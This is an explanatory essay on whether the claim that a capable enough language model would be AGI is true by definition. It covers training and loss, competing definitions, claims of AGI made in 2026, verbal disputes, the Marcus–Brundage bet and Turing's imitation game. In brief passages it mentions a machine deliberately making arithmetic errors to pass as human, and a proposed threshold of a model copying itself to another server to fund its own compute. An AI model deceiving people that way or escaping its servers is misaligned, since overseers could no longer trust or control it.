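# Would a sufficiently capable language model count as AGI, or is that true by definition?

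## Language models, AGI and the claim in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, though people dispute exactly what that requires. A language model is a neural network that engineers train first to predict text and then, usually, to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Researchers have disagreed for several years about whether a language model could become AGI, and one common answer is that of course it could, if it were capable enough. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave that answer confidently in spring 2026 to Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said that OpenAI had settled the debate about how far text models could go, and that "it is going to go to AGI."

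That answer may be less informative than it seems. If "capable enough" only means "capable enough to be AGI", the answer is true by definition and nobody learns anything from it. If it means that training a network on text can produce the breadth that "general" requires, it is a prediction and could be wrong. Much depends on details the answer leaves out, starting with what goes into a language model and what its training rewards.

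### Training on text

Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, such as web pages, books and computer code. Software splits this text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list that may have a hundred thousand entries or more. The model itself is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates the probability that each token on the list comes next.

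The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training program feeds the network a stretch of real text, looks up the probability it gave to the token that came next, and computes a penalty that is larger the lower that probability was. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. No one writes rules of grammar or facts about France into the network, so if it learns either, it does so because they helped to lower the penalty.

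Engineers call this stage pre-training, and it can take a lot of computing power. OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do the arithmetic) in its largest training run so far (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

### What the penalty measures

Predictive loss is the average of these penalties, and lower is better. Take one particular context, and write P(x) for how often people really continue it with token x, and Q(x) for the probability that the model gives to x. The penalty when x turns up is −log₂ Q(x), in bits. A token to which the model gave probability 1/2 costs one bit, a token at 1/4 costs two, and a token at probability 1 costs nothing. Averaging over what people actually write gives

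H(P,Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x)

which information theorists call the cross-entropy of P and Q. Since −log₂ Q(x) equals −log₂ P(x) + log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)], the sum splits in two:

H(P,Q) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

where H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x) and KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

H(P), the entropy, is the uncertainty in the human text. People do not always continue a sentence the same way, and no model can get its average penalty below H(P). KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the amount by which the model's average penalty exceeds H(P). It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q matches P exactly.

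Suppose that after the words "She takes her coffee with" people write "milk" 75% of the time, "sugar" 25% of the time, and nothing else ever. Then H(P) = 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits. A model that gives each word 50% pays one bit whichever word comes, so its loss is 1 and its gap is 0.189. Other models do better or worse:

| Model's probabilities (milk / sugar) | Loss H(P,Q) | Floor H(P) | Gap KL(P‖Q) |
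|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.000 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.944 | 0.811 | 0.133 |
| 99% / 1% | 1.672 | 0.811 | 0.861 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0 |

The model that gives "milk" a probability of 99% has the highest loss. Its top guess is right three times in four, but it loses more than 6.6 bits each time the next word is "sugar". The models at 90% and 75% would also guess "milk", but the 75% model has the lower loss because its probability matches how often "milk" is the next word.

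Real text is less tidy. The floor depends on the context: if the previous page had her giving up dairy, "milk" would become unlikely and the floor would move, and a model could only profit from this if it made use of the previous page. Nor does anybody know P for English prose. Engineers can measure the total loss on text that the model has not met before, but they cannot read off how much of it is floor and how much is gap. They can, however, compare. Two models tested on the same text share the same H(P), so the difference between their losses is exactly the difference between their gaps. (Labs often quote perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. A loss of one bit is a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a fair coin.)

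A language model is trained to match what people write, including their mistakes. A model that did this perfectly would get sums wrong and misspell "accommodate" as often as its sources do.

### From predictor to assistant

A model fresh from pre-training would also make a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with four more, since many documents that contain a question are exam papers. Post-training changes that. In one method, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the kind of answer they prefer more likely. In another, the model attempts tasks whose results software can check, such as sums or programs that have to pass tests, and the training program adjusts the weights to make what the model did on successful attempts more likely. Good pre-training makes post-training easier. Brockman said, in remarks that appear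 in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, that it yields a model that is "more capable to start" and has to make fewer mistakes on the way.

Post-training also complicates the claim about AGI. It rewards the model for pleasing a judge or finishing a task, so the formula above no longer describes what the model is trained to do. People who say that a language model could be AGI may mean that text prediction alone could produce it, which is a bolder view than expecting it from text prediction plus a great deal of trial and error.

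Developers normally freeze a model's weights on release. To write text, the model computes probabilities for the next token, software picks a token according to them and adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again on the longer text. The harness, the software around the model, does the rest. The simplest harness is a chatbot, which passes the conversation so far to the model at every turn and shows the user the reply. An agent harness also sends the model's commands to a web browser or a file system, returns the results as more input, and repeats this until the task is finished. Fried writes that in OpenAI's demonstration of Astra, the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it handled other jobs, including booking a tennis court.

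A model with frozen weights has access to last week's session only if the harness supplies notes from it. This crude arrangement has worked better than many engineers expected. Brockman says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that two years earlier, people would have said models needed to take in very long texts at once, but a scratchpad and shorter texts turned out to go "unreasonably far". He regards whether memory sits in the weights or in a file as a detail, while others think it is one of the central questions.

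The harness can greatly change a model's results. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The model itself was the same in both runs, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes. "A language model" might therefore mean the bare network or the network plus everything around it, and two people can easily argue about whether one is AGI while meaning different things.

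### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on the future of AI and nanotechnology, but the people who later popularized it came up with it independently. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2023) writes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that he chose it in the 2000s as the title for a book of research papers. He had discussed it with several contributors, including Pei Wang, Peter Voss and the future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. A conference series under the same name began in 2006. The phrase appealed to them partly because it echoed "general intelligence" in psychology, the common factor that some psychologists see behind people's scores on different mental tests.

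The word "general" distinguished AGI from most AI of the period, which did one thing, such as reading zip codes or filtering spam. The AGI circle called this "narrow AI". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term "AGI" caught on among researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had distracted the field from its original aim of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard the term as a pejorative because it implied that everyone outside the circle was working on trivial things.

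Goertzel treats a system as narrow if a person has to reprogram it when its task or setting changes slightly. Breadth in this sense is separate from skill. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models barely articulate but general. So "sufficiently capable" does not distinguish how many things a model can do from how well it does them.

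Language models don't fit the old contrast between narrow and general AI well. They are pre-trained on a single task, as a chess engine is, but their uses are open-ended. Agüera y Arcas concluded in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Goertzel concluded that the models of that year were still narrow, and that users failed to notice only because the models were trained on internet text that covers far more ground than any one person does. The two agreed on most of the observable facts about these systems.

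### Five kinds of definition

Goertzel did not think that the lack of an agreed definition was much of a handicap, since biologists manage without one for "life". But the word has drifted a long way. Early talk of AGI usually included physical skill. When robots went on failing at doorknobs and laundry, Mitchell notes, common definitions dropped the physical world and settled on cognitive tasks, and later on whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, collected some of the definitions in circulation in 2026. They fall roughly into five kinds:

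- Performance across tasks. Google DeepMind's version is "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and the usual spirit of such definitions is to look at what a system can do and leave aside how it does it.
- Economic work. OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Elsewhere the company has used a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".
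- The human cognitive profile. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asks for "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can". Taken strictly, a single missing faculty is enough to fail.
- Learning efficiency. François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, wants "a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data". Skills that a system already has count for little here.
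- Autonomy. Cassio Pennachin and Goertzel described a program that solves varied problems and "controls itself autonomously, with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions".

These kinds of definition overlap. OpenAI's economic definition also includes the word "autonomous", which Business Standard treats as a separate condition that a system would have to meet. Toner compares the whole set of definitions to a fuzzy cloud. She argues that using the term "AGI" loosely did no harm when every system was far from meeting any of them. The best current systems, in her view, are now inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others', and listeners can no longer tell from the term what a speaker has in mind.

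### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had reached AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). His personal opinion was "I think we're there," though he left readers to decide for themselves, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." OpenAI's launch materials did not claim that AGI had arrived.

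Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, announced on social media that AGI had arrived and congratulated OpenAI, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*. Nvidia makes the GPUs on which OpenAI trained Astra, and Huang's post mentioned both those chips and the 400,000 that were to come online next. It was his second such declaration of the year, and according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026), he sounded both times as if he was selling hardware. The first time he had at least offered a criterion. R&D World recounts that it was an AI agent creating an app that is briefly worth a billion dollars before it "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. TechSpot adds that he called the milestone senseless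 on an earnings call for the quarter ending in August.

According to the AGI Society, neither September statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Definitions were available, and Constantin quotes OpenAI's, "generally smarter than humans", beside Brockman's remark. But in the Stratechery interview, before the launch, Brockman had not even tied the arrival of AGI to a particular model. "Maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model," he said, but he expected to cross "most people's AGI threshold" somewhere in that sequence.

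## Is the claim true by definition?

Brockman could leave open which of OpenAI's models was AGI because he never said how capable a model must be to qualify. The sentence "a sufficiently capable language model would be AGI" also leaves "sufficiently capable" undefined, and there are at least three ways to define it.

On the easiest reading, "sufficiently capable" means "capable enough to be AGI", which makes the claim true by definition. A sufficiently capable thermostat would be AGI too, because any thermostat that fell short of AGI would not be sufficiently capable. Since the claim is equally true of thermostats, we can't learn anything about language models from it. It would stay true even if no language model ever improved again.

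Surely no thermostat could get that good, but that is a claim about thermostats, not about what words mean. People disagree about whether a language model could get that good.

Another option is to define "sufficiently capable" by a level of performance that can be described without mentioning AGI, such as predictive loss close to its minimum or conversation that no judge can tell from a person's. The sentence then becomes a conceptual claim that anything this good with text would have general intelligence, whether or not anyone could build it. A thermostat that could hold such conversations would also qualify, which is no objection because the claim is about performance. A single description of a possible system that meets the standard but lacks general intelligence would refute it.

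Finally, the sentence can be an empirical claim that training will actually produce a language model that is AGI, given the data, chips and methods that people have or could get. The same claim about thermostats is false. The claim about language models could also turn out to be false, if they stopped improving before they reached AGI.

The conceptual claim and the empirical claim can each be true without the other. Near-perfect prediction might be enough for general intelligence even if training on a finite amount of text never gets near it. Or text prediction might not be enough, and labs might reach AGI anyway through post-training. Brockman's "it is going to go to AGI" is a prediction, so it commits him to the empirical claim but not the conceptual one.

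The claim can change from a prediction into a tautology during a conversation. Suppose someone predicts that language models will be AGI, and a critic names something they can't do. If the speaker replies that a model which couldn't do that obviously wouldn't be capable enough yet, the claim has become true by definition. The term "language model" can also be stretched to include any software that engineers attach to the network. To keep the claim a prediction, the speaker needs a description of AGI that doesn't already settle the question, and several well-known descriptions of intelligence have trouble meeting that requirement.

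### Whatever the tests measure

During the First World War the US Army gave intelligence tests to its recruits, and the public learned with some alarm that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring tried to calm people by explaining what the figure meant, writing that "intelligence is what the tests test."

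On that definition, no intelligence test can be wrong. In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) imagined a committee of sports experts who must measure the athletic capacity of all men, for their whole careers, with tests that take an hour. If athletic capacity is whatever those tests measure, a great marathon runner who does badly on them is unathletic by definition. A week earlier, in *The Mystery of the "A" Men*, Lippmann (1922) contrasted intelligence tests with a foot rule. People have learned to isolate length, whether in soldiers or in bricks, and can check a ruler against an official standard, but nobody has isolated intelligence in that way.

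Boring answered that the definition is narrow but has to come first. He wished psychologists had picked a more technical word than "intelligence", but once they had a fixed measure, they could find out what else correlated with it. When the same people took a different intelligence test, the differences among them came out roughly the same. The short tests that make up a battery, such as arithmetic or verbal relations, agreed with one another less well than whole batteries did. He explained this with a common factor plus many special abilities, which cancel out when the scores are added up. If some other capacity correlated 60% with the tests, he was willing to think of it as 60% intelligence and 40% something else. (A statistician would now square the correlation and say that the two share 36% of their variance.) He also knew of competent army surgeons who had scored low.

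None of these findings follows from the definition. Two tests might have ranked people quite differently, and then "what the tests test" would have been a useless notion. I find that a good answer for people, but it doesn't automatically apply to AI. Someone who equates AGI with a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, has defined a term by a test, as Boring did. They still need evidence like these findings, because a model's abilities may not be related in the way a person's are. For example, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), research suggests that a model's place on Arena, a popular leaderboard, may partly reflect adaptation to the platform rather than general capability.

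### Moving goalposts

Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler made a remark that people usually quote as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler writes in *CV*, his page of adages, that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." The misquotation is about what people call AI. Garson's *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore* lists similar remarks from 1983 onwards, including Severo Ornstein's observation in 1985 that thoroughly solved problems become "just another computer program". Tesler's point was about human vanity. Many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence.

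If we take Tesler's remark literally as a definition, "not yet AGI" is unfalsifiable. Intelligence at any moment is whatever machines can't do at that moment, so no machine ever has it, and anything a machine learns to do stops counting as intelligence. "A sufficiently capable language model would be AGI" is then false by definition, whereas the thermostat reading made it true by definition. Under either reading, we can settle the claim without examining a language model.

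People have changed what they count as intelligence as machines have improved. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts that people treated chess as a proxy for thinking until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, after which it mattered much less. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, meaning judges could not reliably tell it from a person in typed conversation, but the news got little attention. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues that people reclassify each such task as mechanical so that they can keep seeing humans as special.

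Still, dropping a test can be the right thing to do. People had assumed that a machine would need broad ability to play great chess, but Deep Blue won without it, which showed that chess was a poor test of breadth. Benchmarks can also become too easy. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* describes evaluations that their makers expected to be hard for years and that models saturated in months. Nobody can compare two models on a test that both pass, so the makers write a harder one, and to an outsider this looks like bad faith. A fair way to tell a justified change from bad faith is to ask the person who changed the test what result would satisfy them, and then see whether they stick to it.

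In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the opposite complaint, that people who announce AGI have weakened the term until current systems qualify. They say AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and that this meaning stayed broadly stable for many years. Then some people began to equate AGI with benchmark results or a large share of paid work. Huang's billion-dollar app would be another example of a weaker standard. Both they and Hofstadter have a case. The common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world, which made AGI easier to reach, while popular expectations grew to include prize-winning fiction and doctoral mathematics, which made it harder. Anyone can therefore show that the standard has moved by choosing a suitable starting point.

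A fixed definition can have a related problem. In a comment on *AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, one reader insisted that AGI can have no exceptions, so a system is narrow if it can't do some computer task that a typical person can. Under this definition, a single failure is enough to refute a claim of AGI, but no number of successes can establish one, because there is no end to the tasks people do at computers.

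### Training to the test

Early in 2026, four academics, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, argued in a comment in *Nature* that today's language models already have general intelligence, which they took to be "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". They recognized that the word "sufficient" could make the claim true by definition, so they tied it to paradigm cases, examples that everyone accepts. Ordinary people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, and "sufficient" means enough to belong with the people. This standard is vague, but it keeps the claim from being true by definition, because whether a model meets it depends on how the model compares with people.

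*Turing cycles*, a blog reply, objects that the *Nature* comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that people often use interchangeably with superintelligence and that brings C-3PO to mind. The reply treats human-level intelligence as a loose collection of related abilities, so AI has it in one sense but not in another. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the comment's reasoning is circular. The comment relies on functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is what it does, whatever it is made of. Salvaggio argues that engineers build language models to produce the signs of thought that functionalists count as evidence, and that one cannot "use the same tests to build and to evaluate the same system".

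Salvaggio worries that if a lab rewards a model for sounding thoughtful, it will sound thoughtful whether or not it is thinking. Similarly, if a driving school teaches its pupils only the route used in the test, a pass shows that a pupil can drive that route. It is weak evidence that they can drive elsewhere, because they would have passed even if they couldn't.

How much this circularity matters depends on what the test is meant to show. If it is meant to show only the ability itself, the training history is irrelevant, and Salvaggio largely accepts this for code, which either runs or doesn't. The charge of circularity fits post-training on people's preferences better than post-training on tasks that software checks, where a charming wrong answer earns no reward. Examiners can also change the questions. Law students study for the bar exam for months, and people still take a pass as evidence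 of something because the questions are new each year. A test is completely circular only when its items, or the judges' weaknesses, are the same in training and in evaluation. Salvaggio's serious cases are ones like consoling a lonely person, where producing the right words may not be the whole job. Whether the right output could ever be enough is a separate question, and it would remain even if every test were new.

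### Work that stops counting

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with no reference to inner states. Measuring this is complicated because the economic value of work depends partly on whether machines can do it.

Suppose people in a small economy earn $60 a day in total from clerical work and $40 from everything else, and a machine then takes over all the clerical work. At the original prices, the machine outperforms people at 60% of the valuable work, so it meets the definition. But machines are cheap to copy, and competition pushes the price of the clerical work down to $5. The economy's work is now worth $45, and the machine's share is $5, or 11%, so it no longer counts as AGI even though it works as well as before. Something similar happened in farming. Most people once worked on the land, and machines took over most of that labour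 in rich countries. Nobody thinks a tractor outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, because farming is now a small part of those economies.

The remedy is to freeze the list of jobs and their prices on a particular date, much as statisticians track inflation with a fixed basket of goods. Researchers at Berkeley have done part of this by building a benchmark from working professionals' actual assignments, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. Yiyou Sun, who worked on the benchmark, said the aim was to verify predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. But a frozen list goes out of date. A system might do all the work of 2026 and be little use for whatever people are paid to do in 2040.

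### Banning the word

AGI has so many definitions that people who argue about it may disagree only about the word. A verbal dispute is a disagreement that disappears once both sides stop using the contested word. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), takes his main example from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to keep the tree between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its right side, behind it and at its left, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. People who disagree about whether he goes round it would agree once they separated the two meanings.

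For harder cases, Chalmers proposes a test he calls the method of elimination. The two sides stop using the suspect word and look for a sentence they still disagree about that was part of their original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world, and they can go on to argue about that part. For example, two people who disagree over whether a defendant is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he used a knife. If they find no such sentence, the dispute was almost certainly verbal, as it may be when two people disagree over whether Pluto is a planet but agree about everything else.

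Chalmers's subscript gambit handles questions of the form "What is X?" by replacing the word with a numbered term for each definition. We could call a system AGI₁ if it outperforms people at most of the paid work on a fixed list, and AGI₂ if it efficiently picks up skills outside its training data, which is Chollet's definition. Someone who says that AGI has arrived and someone who denies it may both accept that a given model is AGI₁ and not AGI₂. If so, they disagree only about what "AGI" means.

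Whether a dispute over AGI is verbal depends on what the people in it expect the models to do. Much of the disagreement between Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel over the models of 2023 looks verbal. But Goertzel attributed the models' apparent breadth to their training text, which suggests that they would do badly on a task unlike anything on the internet. People could test that prediction without agreeing on what "AGI" means. If Agüera y Arcas expected the models to do well, the two disagreed about the models' abilities as well as the word.

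Banning the word "AGI" affects the three readings differently. The tautology becomes the claim that a model with certain abilities would have those abilities. The empirical claim can easily be restated as a list of things that language models will or won't be able to do by some date. The conceptual claim is harder to restate. Two people may agree on every answer a system would give, in every conversation, and still disagree about whether it understands any of them. If "understands" is banned too, they may have no words left to express their disagreement. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion and allows that a dispute may be substantive even so, as moral disputes would be in a language whose only moral word was "good". He thinks this happens in English only with especially primitive concepts. "AGI" is obviously not one of these, but "understanding" or "consciousness" might be.

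Asking what AGI really means doesn't help much. Chalmers describes a version of the squirrel case in which both people intend to use "go round" as their community does, and the community has only one meaning for it. One of them is then mistaken about the word, but the argument is just as pointless. Quattrociocchi and colleagues may be right about the historical meaning of AGI, but that would show only that others misuse the term. To show anything about the models, they need their separate evidence about reliability and generalization.

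*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who accuses philosophers of a merely verbal dispute, because philosophers are known for articulating their thoughts carefully. The burden is probably lighter when the accusation is against chief executives speaking at product launches.

A verbal dispute can still matter when something depends on the word. Chalmers mentions contracts, laws, and words such as "torture" that change how people treat whatever they are applied to. Scientific American reported that under the agreement Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025, Microsoft kept its special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI announced AGI, and a panel of experts had to verify any such announcement. Those experts would have had to decide what counts as AGI, and a great deal of money would have depended on their decision. According to Brockman,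 the term no longer triggers anything. It still affects people emotionally, though. In the LessWrong post, Gordon (the name commenters use) said that announcing AGI might alert people to the danger. One commenter thought that posts like it mostly made people miserable.

Another commenter there preferred to drop the term "AGI" and list specific thresholds, such as a model that could copy itself to another server and earn enough money to pay for its own computing, or one that could replace a junior remote office worker. People can disagree about when models will reach these thresholds without arguing over what "AGI" means.

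### Fixing the criteria in advance

If people argue without using the word "AGI", they are left with a disagreement about facts. They can keep that disagreement from shifting too by writing down in advance what would settle it.

In his post, Gordon asked himself what he would have required of AGI in 2018, before OpenAI released GPT-2. He decided that it would have had to think and reason in novel ways, make plans, achieve goals, including ones it had set itself, and be flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt" most human tasks. He judged that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both released on 5 February 2026, clearly met the first three criteria. He found the fourth debatable because neither could make a peanut butter sandwich, which he blamed on their harnesses. He called the result "minimum viable AGI", and conceded that the usual picture of AGI also includes continual learning and a robot body.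 But he wrote these criteria in 2026, after seeing the new models, based on what he thought he would "probably" have said in 2018. The fourth criterion is also lenient, because it requires only that a model attempt the tasks. When a commenter complained that he gave no examples, he agreed that he was not trying to make a rigorous argument.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did it properly. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published a bet on ten tasks:

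- Four are within reach of ordinary adults: follow a new film, including when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing anything; and learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, then solve original puzzles in it.
- Two need an expert: write persuasive legal briefs with no made-up cases, and reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
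- Four are at the limit of human ability: write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays and make Nobel-caliber discoveries, all with little or no human help, and convert published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

Brundage wins if AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. He and Marcus left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. A task counts as done if it is feasible at modest cost, say a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Some tailoring to each task is fine, but ten entirely separate systems would not count. Judges whom both men accept will decide. Marcus staked $2,000 for charity and Brundage $20,000. As an ordinary wager, this would make sense for Brundage only if he put his chances above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. But both have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so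 the winner really just gets to choose the charity, and they warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

Brundage and Marcus agreed that completing eight of the ten tasks in their bet would be "strong evidence for the G", but they did not make this the definition of AGI, so people with different definitions could accept the same terms. Three of the tasks require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, and a system that failed all three could score at most seven. Brundage therefore cannot win without at least one achievement that almost no human manages. One reader commented under the post that those three tasks verge on superintelligence. A win for Brundage would be strong evidence of generality, but a broadly capable system could still exist if he lost by a task or two.

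*2025 in AI predictions* records that Marcus had also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, published on 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) put the number solved at "approximately zero". He is a party to the bet, not one of its judges, and OpenAI released Astra the next day. Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles comes very close to meeting the video game task, if the judges accept the harness that preserved its reasoning. The coding task is also closer to being solved than Marcus's estimate implies. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes AI agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, though "not perfectly", work that would take people weeks or months. The bet requires code without bugs, a standard that few human programmers meet at that length.

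Much will depend on words like "reliably" and "engaging", and the two have already had to clarify the terms. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they limited it to proofs that rest on results already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics, and suggested requiring 20 successes out of 20.

A forecaster scoring predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* had similar difficulties. It was easy to judge whether AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but harder to judge whether it could make a video game from a one-paragraph prompt. According to two AI models that the forecaster consulted, this had probably happened, and they cited games on sale whose makers advertised them as almost entirely AI-made. The forecaster suspected that most of those had taken more human help than one paragraph, but thought a good harness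 could probably meet the strict criterion if somebody tried. Marcus and Brundage had anticipated that problem, and their judges may count a task as feasible even if nobody has done it. A more demanding version of the item asked for a text adventure at least ten hours long and, in the forecaster's own opinion, as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*. According to both models, nothing had met it yet.

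## The view that indistinguishable performance is enough

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge has a typed conversation with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to work out which is the machine. It uses one task and one judge, whereas Marcus and Brundage's bet uses ten tasks and a panel. Many people who say that a sufficiently capable language model would be AGI have something like this test in mind. They argue that if no judge can tell the machine's responses from a person's better than by chance, nobody has grounds for crediting the person with general intelligence and denying it to the machine. This is the conceptual claim, with "capable" taken to mean indistinguishable from a person.

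### Turing's game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to decide which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

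Turing asked this question in place of "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Answering the original question would mean defining "think" by how people commonly use the word, and he thought it absurd to settle the matter by something like a Gallup poll. He dropped the word, much as Chalmers recommends, and asked about something people could observe. He conceded that opinions would differ on whether the new question was a fair substitute.

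Typed conversation hides the machine's looks and voice but lets the interrogator test nearly everything else. Turing's sample interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge (the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry), sets a chess problem, and asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the witness answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing doesn't mention the error there, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine.

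Turing recognized that the game was hard on machines. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, and a machine that thought in its own way might likewise fail to pass for a human. He called this a very strong objection, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well. Failing the test therefore proves little about whether a machine can think, and the argument is about what passing would prove.

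People often attribute more to Turing's paper than it contains. The figures of five minutes and 70% come from his prediction that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this prediction is separate from the test and does not set a pass mark. Turing also admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

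Turing also said little about intelligence. Commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran noticed that after the title of Turing's paper, the words "intelligence" and "intelligent" occur only once each, and "intelligence" refers to that of the experimenter building the machine. Easwaran is also unsure that Turing believed in *general* intelligence. Turing had a precise idea of generality for computation, since a universal machine can carry out any other machine's program, but it is not clear that he would have extended the idea to minds. Later writers made the inference from winning the imitation game to being AGI.

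### How people credit each other with minds

The main argument for taking that step comes from Turing's reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that, on the most extreme version of this view, you could be sure that a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. Rather than argue continually about this, he wrote, "it is usual to have the polite convention that everyone thinks."

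He added that examiners already play his game with a single witness when they hold an oral exam to find out whether a student understands something or has only memorised it. He imagined an oral exam for a machine that had written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine says that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. A recording of somebody reading a sonnet couldn't answer like this, because the examiner chooses each question after hearing the last answer. This also partly answers Salvaggio's worry about circular tests.

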